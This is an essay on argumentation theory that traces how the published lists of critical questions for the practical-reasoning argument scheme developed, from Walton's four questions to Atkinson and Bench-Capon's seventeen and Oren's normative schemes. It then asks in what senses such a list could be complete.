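# Can a List of Critical Questions for Practical Reasoning Be Complete?

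## The practical reasoning scheme and how critical questions test it

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do rather than what to believe. Philosophers have written about it since Aristotle, though much less than about belief. Two younger fields now study it too: argumentation theory, which examines how people give, question and rebut reasons in ordinary discussion, and computational argumentation, which turns parts of that activity into formal models that a program can run. Researchers in both fields often describe an argument for an action with an argument scheme, a recurring pattern with slots for the premises and conclusion. They attach to the scheme a list of critical questions, each of which points to a way an argument of that pattern can fail. The published lists for practical reasoning differ in length and content. Whether any of them could be complete is a philosophical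 question, but it also matters in practice when a software agent, a program that selects its own actions, relies on such a list to find flaws in a plan.

### The practical syllogism and its failures

The traditional form of an argument for an action is the practical syllogism. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, take their example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. Lightly reworded, it runs:

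> I have to be in London at 4.15.
> The 2.30 train would get me there at 4.15.
> So I'll catch the 2.30.

Aristotle presented practical reasoning as deduction, but Kenny's traveller reasons in the opposite direction. A deduction would go from catching the train to being in London. The traveller starts from being in London and works back to something that would bring it about. Logicians call this pattern abduction, and a doctor who infers an illness from a symptom reasons in the same way. One can therefore accept both premises and reject the conclusion without contradicting oneself.

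Atkinson and colleagues give three grounds for doing so. The traveller may have another way of reaching London by 4.15, such as driving. Catching the train may stop him from doing something else that afternoon whose results he would want more than being in London. Or the journey may have consequences besides his arrival, such as a fare he can't afford, that are bad enough to make him give up the goal.

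An obvious repair is to add the missing considerations to the premises. In 2001 the philosopher John Searle discussed a syllogism of roughly this kind, though it did not satisfy him: I want E, all things considered; the best way to get E, all things considered, is to do M; so I will do M. Nobody can consider all things, because people have limited time to reason and imperfect information. If someone could, a list of critical questions would be superfluous, since "all things considered" covers every question one might ask. The word "best" is also a problem because it presupposes an order of preference, and in Searle's view people typically form their preferences through practical reasoning rather than before it.

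Designers of software agents have a cruder solution. In the Belief-Desire-Intention architecture, a common design, a program stores beliefs about the world and a library of plans. It works out which of its goals it can currently pursue and commits to the plan that scores highest on a utility function, a fixed numerical measure of how good an outcome is. The library is finite, so the program can check every plan. Side effects should not be a problem either, because the designer knew what they were when approving each plan. Atkinson and colleagues accept this as workable for some systems, but object that it leaves the open-ended part of the reasoning to the designer, who has to foresee the alternatives and consequences even though new ones can turn up at any time.

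### Walton's schemes and the four questions

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, kept the premises unchanged and weakened the claim made for the conclusion. His book *Argumentation schemes for presumptive reasoning* (1996) deals with presumptive arguments, whose conclusions stand until someone makes a good objection. Even when nothing is wrong with such an argument, it is only provisionally acceptable. Lumer (2022) prefers a rival theory but counts Walton's approach among the major paradigms in the field. Presumptive arguments let an inquiry proceed on a tentative conclusion while evidence is still coming in, but they also carry risk. Walton, Reed and Macagno use a borrowed phrase, "necessary but dangerous", to describe them in *Argumentation Schemes*.

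Walton's 1996 book has two schemes for practical reasoning. In the necessary-condition scheme, G is a goal for an agent, doing A is necessary for achieving G, and therefore the agent ought to do A. The sufficient-condition scheme is the same except that doing A is sufficient for achieving G. Kenny's train example fits the sufficient-condition scheme, since the 2.30 will get the traveller to London and nobody has claimed it is the only way to get there.

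Later writers have not kept both schemes. Atkinson and colleagues build only on the sufficient-condition scheme and treat the necessary-condition scheme as the special case where no alternative means exists. Walton seems to have kept only the necessary-condition scheme. Kock (2017) observes in *Deliberative Rhetoric* that the sufficient-condition scheme drops out of Walton's more recent versions.

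*Desires in Practical Reasoning* (2006) argues that an inference from an end to a means is defeasible even when the means is necessary. Further considerations can overturn the inference, because a rational plan may leave some of a person's desires unsatisfied. For example, if the 2.30 is the only way to reach London in time, the traveller can still decide that going to London isn't worth it.

Walton attached four critical questions to the pair of schemes. Atkinson and colleagues match three of them to the three failures of the syllogism.

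| Walton's question (1996) | Put to Kenny's traveller | Failure it tests for |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative means: is there another way to achieve G? | Could you drive? | Another means would do |
| Possibility: can the agent do A? | Is the 2.30 running today? | None of the three |
| Other goals: does the agent have further goals that bear on the choice? | Is there something you would rather do this afternoon? | A more desirable goal forgone |
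| Other consequences: does A have further results that bear on the choice? | Can you afford the fare? | A bad further consequence |

None of the three failures corresponds to the possibility question, because in each one the traveller is assumed to be able to catch the train and the only issue is whether he should. The questions about other goals and other consequences are easy to confuse. The question about other goals concerns what the traveller gives up by going, while the question about other consequences concerns what he gets besides London if he goes.

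According to Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, posing a critical question temporarily defeats an argument, and a satisfactory answer restores the presumption in its favour. Even a minimal answer can be enough. For example, someone who is asked the alternative-means question can reply that she can't think of any other means, and ask whether the questioner can. This restores the presumption in favour of her argument, and the questioner has to produce an actual alternative to get further.

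Walton and Godden therefore distinguish a weak way of posing a question, which only probes, from a strong way, which implies an objection. "Is there another way to get there?" may express simple curiosity. But if the speaker already has the car in mind, the same question amounts to a claim that the train is unnecessary, and he has to give some support for it.

Computational work adopts the strong version. In *Justifying Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney call Walton's critical questions "attacks", because in their model each question comes with a proposed negative answer that the other side has to rebut. An attack is an argument or denial directed at another argument. The change matters a good deal for a program, because the formal methods for weighing arguments can represent attacks but not a question that nobody has begun to answer.

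### How a program weighs arguments

Most of that machinery goes back to Dung's (1995) *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation specifying which arguments attack which. It can be drawn as a graph, with arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows. The content of the arguments does not affect their evaluation.

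A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and every argument that attacks a member is attacked by a member in return. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. Dung offers preferred extensions as a model of what a rational agent could accept.

Some frameworks have several preferred extensions, but one whose attacks form no loops has exactly one. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), Bench-Capon gives a short procedure for finding it. The procedure accepts every argument that nothing attacks, deletes every argument that the accepted ones attack, and repeats these steps on the remaining arguments until none are left. The first step therefore accepts any unattacked argument, whatever its content and however weak it is.

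Dung's framework suits disputes about facts better than disputes about what to do. Bench-Capon gives the example of taxation, where one side wants higher taxes to promote equality and the other wants lower taxes to promote enterprise. The two sides may agree about what each policy would achieve, and that equality and enterprise are both good, but they disagree about which matters more. Equality and enterprise are values, meaning lasting concerns that an action can promote or demote.

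Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation framework therefore labels each argument with a value and adds a set of audiences, each of which ranks the values in its own order of importance. An attack succeeds for an audience unless that audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's, so it also succeeds when the two arguments share a value or the audience has no preference between their values. Arguments about matters of fact carry the value truth, which every audience must rank highest, so no audience can dismiss a factual objection by preferring another value.

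Bench-Capon shows the effect in a case with very few arguments. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin in an accident. About to fall into a coma, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out and uses some of her insulin. The argument in his favour is that a person may use someone else's property to save his own life, which appeals to the value of life. The objection that he infringed Carla's rights appeals to the value of property.

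If these are the only two arguments, nothing attacks the objection, so every audience accepts it. The objection defeats the argument for Hal if the audience puts property first, but the attack fails if the audience puts life first. Both arguments then stand, and that audience accepts that Hal infringed Carla's rights and was justified in doing so.

A third argument is that Carla's rights are intact if Hal compensates her. It attacks the objection, and because both are based on the value of property, the attack succeeds under any ranking of values. This defeats the only objection to the argument for Hal, so both audiences accept it. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it is accepted under every ranking.

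The case also bears on a complaint that Kock makes against Walton. In *Is Practical Reasoning Presumptive?* he argues that it is misguided to model practical reasoning as presumptive. Practical reasoning is about proposals rather than propositions, he says, so there are normally several good reasons on both sides, and weighing them is necessarily partly subjective. Value-based evaluation is consistent with much of this, since each audience has its own ranking of values, and the audience that puts life first accepts reasons on both sides. It fits Kock's view less well when the audience puts property first. In the two-argument version, that audience does not accept the fact that Hal would otherwise have died as a reason, although it is surely still a good reason that other reasons outweigh.

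### Where the attacks come from

Dung's definition and Bench-Capon's extension of it both start from a given graph of arguments. In the design that Atkinson and colleagues sketch for software agents, the program builds the graph itself. It stores beliefs about the current situation, a set of actions with their preconditions and results, a set of desires, and, for each value, a function that scores every desire between −1 and 1. A negative score means that satisfying the desire demotes the value. There is a presumptive argument for an action if its preconditions are consistent with the program's beliefs and its result would satisfy a desire with a positive score on some value.

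The program applies the critical questions as further tests of the same sort. To look for a harmful side effect, it checks whether the action would also bring about something with a negative score on a different value. If it finds one, it adds a node for the objection and an arrow from that node to the argument for the action. After running all the tests, it evaluates the graph under its value ranking. The agent licenses an action if it accepts an argument for the action after weighing all the attacks it can construct.

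If the program has no test for a consideration, that consideration never becomes a node, and the evaluation cannot make up for its absence. In Hal's case, for example, Bench-Capon adds the objection that Hal put Carla's life in danger by taking the insulin. The objection and the argument it attacks both have the value life, so no ranking of values can make the attack fail. Hal's argument then needs a new defence, which Bench-Capon finds in the fact that Carla had plenty of insulin.

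Before anyone mentioned the danger, though, the argument for Hal was acceptable to every audience, however it ranked the values. It would have been acceptable even if Carla had been down to her last dose. A person might still think of the danger later and raise it, but a software agent considers only the attacks that its questions lead it to construct, and it accepts any argument that none of them targets.

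## How the published lists of questions differ

Walton published lists of critical questions for practical reasoning both before and after his four questions of 1996. He published an older necessary-condition scheme in 1990 and again in 1997, and Walton and Godden reprint it with its five premises and five questions. They consider each question tied to one of the premises. The table below pairs each question with the premise it fits best, with the wording slightly shortened.

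| Premise | Question |
|---|---|
| Goal: my goal is to bring about A | Do I have other goals that could conflict with realising A? |
| Alternatives: on the information I have, at least one of B₀, B₁, … Bₙ is necessary for A | Are there means of realising A other than B? |
| Selection: I have chosen Bᵢ as an acceptable, or the most acceptable, member of that set | Is B an acceptable alternative, or the best one? |
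| Practicality: as far as I know, nothing unchangeable prevents me from bringing about Bᵢ | Is it possible for me to do B? |
| Side effects: bringing about A is more acceptable to me than not bringing about Bᵢ | Does B have negative side effects that I ought to consider? |

The conclusion is that the agent must bring about Bᵢ. No single means has to be necessary, but the agent must use at least one member of the set. Someone who has to get from Liverpool to London might list the train, the car and the coach, and then choose the train. The question about alternative means covers anything missing from her list, such as a flight, and the question about the best option covers her choice from the list. The 1996 list has no counterpart to the question about the best option.

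The premises and questions are less closely connected than Walton and Godden suggest. A can be my goal even if it conflicts with another of my goals, so the question about conflicting goals goes beyond the goal premise. The side-effects premise compares achieving the goal with avoiding the means. It doesn't mention side effects, so a person could accept it without considering what else the means would bring about.

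### Walton's revision of 2007

In 2007 Walton replaced this scheme with two shorter ones, both quoted in Baumtrog's *Considering the role of values in practical reasoning argumentation evaluation* (2013). In the instrumental scheme, I have a goal G, bringing about A is "necessary (or sufficient)" for bringing about G, and therefore I should, practically speaking, bring about A. Because the words in brackets still allow for sufficient conditions, Kock's observation that the sufficient-condition scheme drops out of Walton's later work is only partly right. In *Goal-Based Reasoning for Argumentation*, Walton uses the phrase "a means to realize G" and explains that a means is typically a necessary condition, as paying tuition is for graduating, but sometimes a sufficient one, as swatting a mosquito is for killing it.

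The instrumental scheme has five questions, which *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) applies to planning in mathematics. They concern whether other goals conflict, what alternative actions there are, which action is most efficient, whether the proposed action is practically possible, and what other consequences it would have. Macagno and Walton consider the lack of values one of the scheme's crucial limitations, since people often accept or reject a proposal because of their values.

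The value-based scheme adds a premise that my values support G. It has seven questions, here slightly reworded:

- What other goals of mine might conflict with G?
- How well do my values support G, or is G at least consistent with them?
- What other actions that would bring about G should I consider?
- Which of all these actions, A included, is arguably the most efficient?
- Which of them is arguably the best in light of my values?
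- What grounds are there for thinking that I can, in practice, do A?
- Does A have consequences whose negative value might exceed the positive value of G?

The possibility question now requires the agent to give grounds, whereas a bare "yes" would answer the older version. The consequences question now covers only negative side effects that might outweigh the goal, rather than any worth considering. The agent therefore has to weigh some side effects against the goal before it can answer, and it could overlook a set of small drawbacks because none is serious enough on its own.

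Baumtrog tests the seven questions by writing out the answers Anders Breivik might have given. Breivik killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo in 2011 and then 69 others, mostly teenagers, on the island of Utøya. In these imagined answers, his goal of preventing Norway from becoming more multicultural fits his far-right values and conflicts with none of his other goals. He has considered entering politics or writing a book, but thinks both are too slow. He grants that the deaths count against the plan, but claims that multiculturalism would cause more suffering in the long run.

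Baumtrog accepts that these are bad answers and that a more self-critical person would have found objections. But more careful answers from Breivik would not solve the first problem Baumtrog identifies, which is that the questions about values all concern "my values" and none is about whether those values are good.

### From four questions to sixteen

In 2006, Atkinson and colleagues started from Walton's four questions of 1996. They found the word "goal" ambiguous, and showed why with another train journey. Someone in Liverpool wants to say goodbye to a friend in London who is about to leave for Australia indefinitely. She has to be in London before 4.30 to catch him, and the 1.30 train arrives at 4.15.

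She could justify taking the train by saying that she wants to be in London before 4.30, that she wants to see her friend before he leaves, or that friendship requires her to see him. All three statements give her goal in Walton's sense, but Atkinson and colleagues point out that they allow different alternatives. If the goal is to be in London, she has to find another way of getting there, perhaps by driving. If it is to see her friend, she could drive to Heathrow instead of going to London and say goodbye there. If the friendship is what matters, a telephone call and an apology may be enough.

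Atkinson and colleagues therefore divide Walton's goal into a state, a goal and a value. A state is a set of propositions about the world, each true or false. A goal is a formula built from those propositions that picks out the features of the new state the agent wants, not those that merely come with it. A value is the reason for wanting those features. They deny that a value is just a higher goal, because two people can want the same goal for different reasons. Their full scheme has five slots: in circumstances R, we should perform action A, to reach new circumstances S, which will realise goal G, which will promote value V.

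With the goal divided, Walton's question about alternatives becomes three, one for each reading of the train example. His question about other goals becomes two, which ask whether the action would promote some other value and whether it rules out another action that would. His question about other consequences also becomes two, because a side effect can demote either the value the agent is trying to promote or a different one. The possibility question stays as it was, which brings the total to eight.

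The other eight come from matters that Walton had taken for granted. He assumed that the premise linking the action to the goal reflected what the agent knew or reasonably believed, so he attached no question about whether it was true. Atkinson and colleagues add three such questions and then split them up:

- Will the action bring about the goal in these circumstances? This has four parts: whether the circumstances are possible, whether they are actual, whether the action has the stated consequences, and whether it achieves the goal.
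- Does the goal promote the value? This has two parts, the second being whether the value is a legitimate one.
- Is the goal possible? This also has two parts, one for the resulting state as a whole and one for the features of it that the agent wants.

These three add 4, 2 and 2 to the count, and Walton's four add 3, 2, 2 and 1 (the 1 is for the possibility question). The total is 16.

Some of this growth comes from the number of slots. The circumstances, the action, the consequences and the goal each have a question about whether they are possible, while Walton asked this only about the action. A scheme with six slots would probably have produced a longer list even if no one had noticed a new way for a plan to fail.

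### The seventeenth question

Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, restated the sixteen questions in terms of a transition model. This is a formal map of the possible states of the world, the actions that lead from one to another, and the values each change promotes or demotes. They also renumbered the questions and added a seventeenth. The table gives their questions in shortened form and applies each to the farewell trip. The examples for CQ5 to CQ7 come from the 2006 paper, and the others extend the same story.

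| No. | Question | The farewell trip | Origin in Walton's four |
|---|---|---|---|
| | *Formulating the problem* | | |
| CQ2 | Does the action have the stated consequences? | Does the 1.30 reach London at 4.15? | None |
| CQ3 | Will the action, with those consequences, bring about the goal? | If she is in London by then, will she see him? | None |
| CQ4 | Does the goal realise the value stated? | Would a hurried goodbye do anything for the friendship? | None |
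| CQ12 | Are the circumstances as described possible? | Can he be in London if his flight left this morning? | None |
| CQ13 | Is the action possible? | Is there a 1.30 train today? | Possibility |
| CQ14 | Are the consequences as described possible? | Can any train cover the distance in that time? | None |
| CQ15 | Can the desired goal be realised? | Can anyone visit him today? | None |
| CQ16 | Is the value indeed a legitimate value? | Is friendship worth promoting? | None |
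| | *Establishing the facts* | | |
| CQ1 | Are the believed circumstances true? | Is he still in London? | None |
| CQ17 | Is the other agent guaranteed to do its part? | Will he wait for her? | None |
| | *Choosing an action* | | |
| CQ5 | Are there other ways to the same consequences? | Could she drive to London? | Alternative means |
| CQ6 | Are there other ways to the same goal? | Could she meet him at Heathrow? | Alternative means |
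| CQ7 | Are there other ways to promote the same value? | Would a telephone call do? | Alternative means |
| CQ8 | Does a side effect demote the value? | Would he resent an uninvited visit? | Other consequences |
| CQ9 | Does a side effect demote some other value? | Can she afford the fare? | Other consequences |
| CQ10 | Does the action promote some other value? | Does she really want a day out in London? | Other goals |
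| CQ11 | Does the action preclude another that would promote some other value? | Would she miss her sister's concert? | Other goals |

The three groups correspond to stages of reasoning. Eight questions concern how an agent models the problem, meaning which states, actions and values it includes and how it connects them. Two concern the facts, namely which state the agent is in and what the other agents will do. The remaining seven concern the choice between actions, which depends on how the agent ranks its values.

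The seventeenth question, CQ17, arose from the new formalism. In a transition model, the next state depends on a joint action, which consists of one action by each agent. The woman can decide to take the train, but she can't decide that her friend will wait. In the notation of Atkinson and Bench-Capon, τ(q, j) is the state that results when the agents perform joint action j in state q. CQ17 produces an attack when there are two joint actions, jₙ and jₘ, in which the agent does the same thing but τ(q, jₙ) ≠ τ(q, jₘ). In this example, she travels in both, but he waits in jₙ and leaves early in jₘ.

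In ordinary conversation, CQ3 would cover the possibility that he leaves early, since her being in London at 4.15 would then not result in a meeting. But the formal versions of CQ2 and CQ3 concern the result of the joint action she is counting on, in which he waits, and that action would have the result she claims. Once the model represents other people's choices separately, doubts about those choices need another question.

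CQ10 differs from the other questions because a positive answer gives a further reason for the action. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe it as a challenge to the justification rather than to the action. If the woman mainly wants a day out, she may still be right to take the train, but friendship isn't her real reason.

Putting the questions into symbols can also change what they cover. The formal CQ1 requires both that the actual state differ from the one the agent assumes and that the action be impossible in the actual state. If the friend flew out yesterday, the woman's belief is false and her trip is pointless, but the 1.30 still runs, so the definition taken literally yields no attack. CQ16 seems to be what Baumtrog found missing from Walton's list, but in symbols it is only the claim that the value is not in V, the model's set of values. It would not exclude Breivik's values if they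 were in that set. CQ3, CQ4, CQ6 and CQ15 also lose content, because the 2007 model has only a limited notion of a goal, which its designers later repaired in *States, goals and values*.

Even the count of seventeen depends on whether variants are counted separately, because a critic can put many of the questions more or less forcefully. With CQ4, for instance, she can deny that the goal promotes the value, or go further and claim that it demotes the value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon number these variants as a single question.

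### Later effects and norms

The 2007 list covers nothing beyond the next state. *Action-State Semantics for Practical Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009) began to remove this limit by adding schemes for actions that prepare for something later, such as booking a ticket today to go to the theatre tomorrow. It also added a scheme for actions worth doing for their own sake, such as walking in the sunshine.

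They found that the 2007 version could generate irrelevant questions as well. It required the agent to specify the resulting state completely, so a critic could object to details that had nothing to do with the justification. If the woman's description of her arrival in London included a dry platform, for example, a critic could attack her argument on the grounds that it was going to rain.

In 2014, Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Taking the Long View* treated later effects more systematically. It classifies what an action can do to a proposition that matters to the agent. In the next state, the action can achieve the proposition, remove it, maintain it or avoid it. Over the longer term, the action can ensure that the proposition becomes true and stays true, or prevent it from being true again. It can also enable the agent to achieve the proposition on the following move, or risk losing it then.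 Together with the value of the action itself, these effects give twelve kinds of reason, six for acting and six against. The 2007 scheme had covered only achieving or removing a proposition and the value of the action itself.

Their example is a chess player who can force a draw at once by repeating moves. He could also play a safe variation, which wins if the opponent makes a mistake and otherwise leads to the same draw, or play adventurously, with a real chance of either winning or losing. If he looks only at the next state, repeating moves saves time and the adventurous move is exciting, but the safe variation only takes longer, so he has no reason to choose it. If he looks one step further, he sees that the safe variation could win without risking a loss, which makes it worth trying if he cares more about satisfaction than about time. He also sees a drawback to the adventurous move,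 since he may lose and regret passing up the draw.

Leaving out a question usually means missing an objection, but here, looking only at the next state means missing the reason for what may be the best move. Even careful testing of the other two moves would reveal that reason only through a question about alternatives that also covered what happens after the next state.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon also make it harder to raise a doubt about other agents. The critic must give a reason why the friend might be expected to leave early, not just say that he could, and the reason must come from the friend's values, not the woman's. For example, he might rather reach the airport in good time than see her. The critic therefore needs a second piece of practical reasoning, on the friend's behalf, which is itself open to critical questions.

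Another addition covers legal and moral rules. If an agent treats respect for the law as one value among others, it can break the law whenever it ranks another value, such as money, higher. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that a legal or moral prohibition could instead block the step from the premises to the conclusion. This kind of objection is called an undercutter, and an agent cannot dismiss it by ranking its values differently. They are unsure whether this is ever desirable, and suggest it only for situations in which individual preferences have to stay within fixed limits.

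Oren, in *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning*, puts norms at the centre. Norms here are obligations, prohibitions and permissions. An agent can violate an obligation if its goal is important enough, and a permission works as an exception, so that what would have been a violation isn't one. The arguments are about whole sequences of actions, and seven critical questions apply to them:

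- To the claim that a sequence should be carried out: is another sequence available, and is another one preferable?
- To the claim that one sequence is better because it achieves a goal: does some other sequence achieve a more important goal, and does this one violate a norm?
- To the claim that a sequence is worse because it violates a norm: does the goal matter more than the violation, does the violation avert a more serious one, and does a permission cancel it?

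Oren illustrates the method with an employee who can either go to work or visit her sick mother in hospital. Her boss is obliged not to fire her but may do so if she stays away. When the employee ranks the visit above her job, the only surviving outcome is that she visits her mother and keeps the job. Oren calls this result odd and attributes it to a missing preference, because the model doesn't include any wish by the boss to fire her. When Oren gives the boss the goal that she either work or lose her job, visiting her mother means losing the job. All seven questions were available throughout, so the odd result came from the missing preference and not from a gap in the list.

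### What is new on each list

In the table below, "general" means that a broader question covers the consideration without singling it out, and "assumed" means that the matter counts as settled in the model before questioning begins. The 2007 column gives Walton's value-based list.

| Consideration | Walton 1990 | Walton 1996 | Walton 2007 | CQ1 to CQ17 | Look-ahead schemes 2014 | Oren |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
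| Alternatives | yes | yes | yes | CQ5–CQ7 | yes | yes |
| Feasibility | yes | yes | yes | CQ13–CQ15 | yes | assumed |
| Side effects on the same value | general | general | general | CQ8 | yes | no |
| Side effects on other values | general | general | general | CQ9 | yes | no |
| Conflicting goals | yes | yes | yes | CQ11 | yes | yes |
| True circumstances | no | no | no | CQ1 | yes | assumed |
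| Legitimacy of the value | no | no | no | CQ16 | assumed | no |
| Others' cooperation | no | no | no | CQ17 | yes | assumed |
| Later effects | general | general | general | no | yes | yes |
| Norms | no | no | no | only as values | optional | yes |
| Probability | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Irreversibility | no | no | no | no | partly | no |

The later lists do not always include everything in the earlier ones. Oren's list covers norms and later effects but not values, and Oren leaves combining them with values for future work. Later effects appear in Walton's lists, drop out in 2007 and return in 2014. Walton set no limit on how soon other consequences had to occur, so a critic could use his question to object to something that would happen next year. The transition model introduced the limit of a single step. The look-ahead schemes therefore add something new to CQ1 to CQ17, but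 they are a more exact version of what Walton's four questions already covered.

The same holds for the questions that came from splitting the goal. CQ5 to CQ7 all concern alternatives, and CQ8 and CQ9 both concern consequences. The separate questions are still useful, because a critic who thinks only about ways of getting to London is unlikely to suggest a telephone call. The split between CQ8 and CQ9 also affects the outcome, since a ranking of values can dismiss an objection from CQ9 but not one from CQ8. A program that had only the general question would still need to distinguish the two kinds of objection.

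CQ1, CQ16 and the questions about norms have a better claim to be new, since a plan can fail on any of them after passing all four of Walton's questions. But Walton and Godden report that Bart Verheij, who designs systems for diagramming legal arguments, sees no need for a critical question that, like CQ1, merely asks whether a premise is true. Anyone can deny a premise, whatever the scheme, so on that view CQ1 to CQ4 only spell out a right every critic already has, and Walton was correct to leave them out. This objection is convincing when the critic is a person, but a program can deny a premise only if one of its questions leads it to.

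The length of a list is therefore a poor guide to what it covers. Walton's value-based list and Oren's both have seven questions, but they have little in common besides questions about alternatives and competing goals. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024), a paper on having language models write critical questions, combines Walton's questions about alternatives and efficiency into one template, which shortens the list without removing anything.

 

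The difference between lists matters when someone counts answers. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing the commitments of software agents, measures critical-question coverage by dividing the number of questions answered by the number that apply. Its representative questions for practical reasoning include whether the action achieves the goal and whether there are alternatives. An agent can get full marks on such a measure while ignoring a serious side effect if its list has no question about side effects.

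Probability is missing from every column. CQ17 is about whether the other agent is *guaranteed* to cooperate, which is rarely true, so it doesn't distinguish a friend who will almost certainly wait from one who probably won't. In the chess example, Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that the choice depends partly on how confident the player is of outplaying his opponent. But none of their twelve kinds of reason includes that confidence, since they class an action as either risking a loss or not, however likely the loss is.

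Irreversibility is covered somewhat better. The 2014 schemes can express that an action would rule something out for good, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that a permanent loss might count as a stronger reason than a mere risk. But they leave the ordering of such reasons to future work, and no list has a question about whether the agent could undo the action if it turned out to be a mistake.

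A question about likelihood does appear elsewhere in the literature. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), which describes the winning entry in a competition for generating critical questions with language models, adapts its templates from Walton and his co-authors. Its templates for practical reasoning include questions about conflicting goals, alternatives and efficiency. The question of whether the good consequences are likely to occur belongs to a different scheme, the argument from positive consequences. "Take the 1.30, because then you'll see him" fits either scheme, so whether a critic asks how likely the meeting is can depend on how they have classified the argument.

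## What it means to call a list complete

Most lists for practical reasoning have no question about how likely a plan is to succeed. Whether that makes them incomplete depends on what "complete" means, and it can mean at least five things. These meanings have no settled names, so the names in the table are only labels. A good answer here is one that the available information supports, even if it later turns out to be false.

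| Sense | A list is complete in this sense if |
|---|---|
| Premise coverage | every premise of the scheme has a question that tests it |
| Model coverage | every element of a given formal model has a question that tests it |
| Provisional sufficiency | on a fixed body of information, good answers to all the questions are enough for accepting the conclusion for now |
| Final sufficiency | good answers to all the questions are enough for accepting the conclusion for good, whatever comes to light later |
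| Stopping rule | a rule determines when a critic may no longer ask further questions |

Premise coverage and model coverage can be checked by going through the premises or elements one at a time. The two kinds of sufficiency can't be checked this way because they depend on whether the plans that pass the questions are acceptable. A stopping rule is part of the discussion rather than the list. For example, a ten-minute limit on questions would end the discussion whether the list was good or bad.

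Final sufficiency implies provisional sufficiency, because answers that settle a matter for good also settle it for now. But neither kind of coverage implies either kind of sufficiency. A list can have a question for every element of a model and still miss whatever the designer left out of the model.

### Covering the premises

Walton's 1990 list roughly achieves premise coverage, but his 1996 list doesn't, because it has no question about whether the action would achieve the goal. But premise coverage is easy to get without learning anything new. *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* (Walton and Reed 2002) discusses the scheme for expert opinion, whose basic premises are that a source is an expert in some subject and that the source asserts something within it. The scheme has six critical questions, such as whether the expert is credible and whether other experts agree.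 Walton and Reed rewrite each question as an extra premise. The scheme then seems complete by itself, although it covers no new way for an expert to be wrong. Walton and Reed still prefer to keep the questions separate, because the shorter version makes it clear what gives the argument its weight.

Becker, a critic of the approach, thinks that most critical questions could be implicit premises, and that some of the others are general rules of behaviour, such as checking one's sources. If so, premise coverage depends largely on where a list's author draws the line between premises and questions. But there are other reasons to want it. *Designing Critical Questions for Argumentation Schemes* (2021) recommends pairing questions closely with individual premises and keeping them open-ended, so that people can grade a piece of reasoning instead of just passing or failing it.

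### Walton and Godden's completeness problem

In 2002, Walton and Reed used the phrase "completeness problem" for a worry about endless questioning. Someone who has asked whether an expert is trustworthy, and received a satisfactory answer, can go on to ask whether she is biased, honest and conscientious. Each answer may raise more specific questions, and the person relying on the expert needs some point at which his argument counts. Walton and Godden also ask whether the evaluation of an argument is ever complete enough for its conclusion to deserve acceptance. Their reasoning has four steps:

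1. New information can always defeat an argument based on one of these schemes.
2. Its evaluation can therefore never close for good, but only relative to a particular body of information.
3. Even relative to a fixed body of information, the critical questions do not exhaust the assessment.
4. The argument therefore stays open to further questioning until the dialogue itself closes.

The claim about new information is hard to dispute for practical reasoning. At two o'clock, Kenny's traveller may have good answers to all of Walton's questions about the 2.30 to London. At twenty past, a signal fails and the train can't leave. Nothing was wrong with the questions, or with his answers given what he knew at two.

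Whether this rules out final sufficiency depends on what counts as a good answer. Suppose a list included the question "Does anything, known or unknown, make the plan a mistake?" If the true answer is no, no later discovery could make the plan wrong, though it might make the plan look wrong. But nobody can know that answer. People and programs can only answer from the information they have, and final sufficiency is impossible for those answers.

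This is less of a drawback than one might expect. Blair (1999), in *A Theory of Normative Reasoning Schemes*, objects that when Walton calls such reasoning "provisional", he confuses being open to defeat with being insecure. Someone who has made a promise and finds that no exception applies definitely ought to keep it, even though she may have overlooked something. Similarly, the traveller has no reason to hesitate at two o'clock just because a signal might fail.

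### Whether good answers can suffice for now

The claim that the questions do not fully assess an argument, even on fixed information, matters more because it rules out provisional sufficiency, but it is also less secure. In 2005, Walton and Godden supported it with three general tests that Pinto, Blair and Parr suggest for any argument: whether the premises are acceptable, whether they support the conclusion well enough, and whether anything else in the available information counts against it. Some critical questions reflect these tests, while others address a feature peculiar to one scheme. An argument can therefore have a satisfactory answer to every critical question for its scheme and still fail a general test.

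This observation is about existing lists and doesn't show that no list could do better. One could write the three general tests as three questions, and good answers to all of them would be enough for provisional acceptance.

Godden and Walton (2007), in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, come close to conceding this. They adopt a similar standard, on which an argument is good if and only if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Critical questions test only for the typical ways in which arguments of a given kind fall short of this standard. Good answers to all of them are necessary but not sufficient for a good argument, because an argument can also fail in an untypical way.

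In this version the claim holds for every list of critical questions, but largely because of how Godden and Walton define them. "Does anything else you know count against this?" doesn't pick out a typical failure, so it is not a critical question in their sense. Their definition does reflect a real trade-off, though, because such a general question leaves nothing out but gives no hint of where to look.

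Someone with all the information could, in principle, write a sufficient list of specific questions. With ten facts, a critic could ask whether each one counts against the plan, but would also have to ask about combinations, since a bridge's weight limit is a problem only if the lorry is heavier. Ten facts give 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations, counting single facts, and twenty give more than a million. That list would be useless for any other decision, whereas the published lists have to work for decisions whose facts could not have been known when the lists were written.

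Blair has other reasons for thinking that nobody can write a perfect list. His example is accepting a claim because someone else makes it. Situations differ unpredictably, and some call for questions that are irrelevant elsewhere. It can matter how fully a source meets a condition and how confident the listener needs to be, and listeners need more confidence when a life is at stake. Considerations can conflict, as when doctors in an emergency ward need certainty but have only minutes to decide.

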